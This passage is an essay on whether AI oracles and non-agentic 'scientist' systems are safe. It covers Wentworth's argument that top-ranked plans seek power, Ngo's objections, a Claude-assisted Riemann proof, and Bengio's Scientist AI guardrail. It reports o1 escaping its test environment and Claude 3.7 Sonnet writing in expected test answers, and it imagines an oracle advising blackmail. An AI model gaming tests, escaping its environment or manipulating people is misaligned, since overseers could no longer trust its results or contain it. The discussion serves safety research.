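In a similar thought experiment, a user asks a very knowledgeable oracle for the plan most likely to beat a chess grandmaster. It advises the user to ask the grandmaster how the trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that somebody knows about an affair and deliberately loses. The oracle has the same goal as an ordinary chess program and only displays advice, but its advice differs because its model includes people and it can suggest things other than chess moves.

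General-purpose language models are closer to this oracle than to a chess program. They have learned about processors, money and people from text, and when they can run commands or send messages, they also have options for acting in the world. *Aren't AIs just tools?* claims that AIs become more driven and more agent-like as training makes them more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers. Both models could already run or write code that had effects, so the examples are good evidence that a system may use its options in ways nobody asked for, but not that planning alone gives it those options.

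### Whether the danger lies in the plans

John Wentworth thinks the danger lies in plans themselves rather than in whatever executes them. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with him from 2022, describes an imaginary list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources and setting up something that pursues the goal by predicting consequences, because these methods help with nearly everything. Most ways of acquiring resources harm people, because human values are complicated and few plans respect them all. An oracle that picks from the top of the list will therefore probably return a dangerous plan, even if it has no aims and cannot act.

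The natural response is to read each plan and reject the harmful ones, and its reliability depends on the share of plans that are acceptable. In the conversation, Wentworth acknowledges that many people picture an oracle producing 100 plans, about half of them reasonable. If they are right, an inspector who approves every acceptable plan and 1% of the harmful ones will end up with a set of approved plans that is 99% acceptable. If only one workable plan in 1,000 is acceptable, the same inspector will approve about ten harmful plans for each acceptable one, so only 9% of the approved plans will be acceptable. To reach 99% again, the inspector could approve only about one harmful plan in 100,000.

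The argument depends on that proportion, which comes from counting all possible plans equally. No real system generates plans that way. A language model trained on human writing is far more likely to propose a clinical trial than a random scheme that would also work, so a much larger share of its proposals might be acceptable. Wentworth could reply that ordinary proposals haven't cured cancer, and that the harder a system searches for one that will, the less it can rely on the plans people usually suggest. How quickly this happens as tasks get harder is an empirical question.

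Richard Ngo raised a related difficulty in a reply. He replaced curing cancer in the argument with other tasks, from beating a grandmaster at chess, through founding a billion-dollar company, to taking over the galaxy. The argument plainly fails for chess, and Ngo was willing to grant that it works for the galaxy, so we can't tell from its structure alone whether it works for curing cancer. Humans may need a great deal of agency to cure a disease, but Ngo thinks people are so badly optimised for abstract thinking that a much less agentic system might beat us at it, as chess programs beat us at chess.

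One reader suggested that a task is safe if it is easy or isolated from the real world, and dangerous if it is hard and closely tied to it. Ngo asked why tasks should become dangerous at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another reader argued that only a system that outwits people could build a company with a real product and strong competitors, and that outwitting competitors isn't far from outwitting everyone. That is a reason for caution about one kind of task, but it still doesn't establish how hard a task must be to become dangerous.

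Others objected that a powerful enough optimiser is dangerous even at chess, since it might drug its opponent or seize computers to check its moves. Ngo agreed but thought this was beside the point. He wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do a given task would be. He compared this with asking whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Humans had not, because their intelligence is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. An AI might instead be much better at science than at gaining power.

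### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was also on Ngo's list of tasks, and he guessed that Wentworth's argument fails for it. Bostrom imagined the opposite outcome in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI responds to the task by converting the solar system into computing machinery (recounted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

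On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four kinds of machine check, including one with an independently written checker, found no errors.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement describing the collaboration. Alpöge had been combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe". He singles out Claude's suggestion to apply a construction called the theta lift about √X times in succession, which the proof does to estimate a sum over prime powers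 up to X. The announcement's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November.

Ngo's guess looks right, judging by the outcome. A search for a proof produced one, using computing power that a company had already provided. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, points out that Claude could have broken into Harvard's mathematics department to look for someone else's solution, and that no such break-in made the news. That is weak evidence about everything the model tried along the way, but it is some evidence against the idea that any search powerful enough for such a hard task must involve acquiring power.

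We can learn much less from the proof about how little agency is enough. Claude models more than mathematics, unlike a specialised theorem prover, and Snider describes it as a system that people can leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks, which is a good description of an agent. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis with a system that only plans, so we don't know whether one could. We also can't tell how much of the long-range planning Claude did. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, credits "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model, whereas Alpöge says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Both could be true if Alpöge chose the direction and Claude worked out most of the steps.

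Mathematics also avoids the problem of inspecting plans. Alpöge said that the written-out argument was 60,000 pages long and that most of it was probably unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Hardly anyone could read that much, but nobody has to trust Claude or understand its strategy, because the checker accepts a correct proof and rejects a flawed one. A proof also affects nobody while it is being checked. A plan to cure cancer has no such checker, so whoever inspects it has to predict its effects on millions of people.

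Snider concludes hopefully that superhuman research has arrived before broad autonomy in the real world, so AI may be able to help make AI safe. One reader asked how research differs from real-world autonomy, apart from the lack of a robot body. The question is fair, because research on a computer can involve running programs, using other people's work and managing a project for weeks. Another reader replied that this is good news only if making AI safe is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, and suspected that it is considerably harder.

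Häggström and Yudkowsky read the proof as a warning. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the methods behind it to work for anything that can be tested, including making AI better at making AI. Williams thinks the ability might not carry over, and that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. Neither outcome would refute Ngo. Yudkowsky's warning would apply even if the system that found the proof had wanted nothing, because it is about what people will build with the same methods.

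### A scientist without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would do research without being an agent. Its task would be to explain the world rather than act in it or please anyone. One part generates theories that could explain the available observations, and another answers questions by working out what those theories imply. Both keep track of uncertainty. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, and one gives a drug a 90% chance of working while the other gives it 30%, the system should answer 60% instead of choosing one theory's estimate.

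Older objections to oracles also apply to this design. Gwern repeats Bostrom's objection that a system can make its answers more accurate by changing the world to make it easier to predict. A forecaster rewarded when its forecasts come true might prefer self-fulfilling ones, such as a warning of a bank run. Scientist AI is less exposed to this problem because a system that fits theories to past observations gains nothing from what happens after it answers. But this protection depends on Scientist AI being trained that way and on the training having the intended effect.

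Gwern's argument about data is harder to avoid. Scientists choose their experiments, and the melting-point example shows how much slower it can be to learn from chance observations. If people choose the experiments for the system, they may slow its learning. If the system recommends experiments and people routinely run them, it influences the world through those recommendations. Still, a system that picks experiments only for what they would reveal has a much narrower aim than one that picks them for their other effects.

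Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail needs no goal of its own. But a planner needs the same ability to predict what an action will cause. Someone could list a hundred possible actions, ask the system how likely each one is to make them rich, and write a few lines of code that carry out whichever scores highest. Karnofsky's separation of calculating from executing, which lets programmers remove the second step from an agent, also lets a user add that step to a tool.
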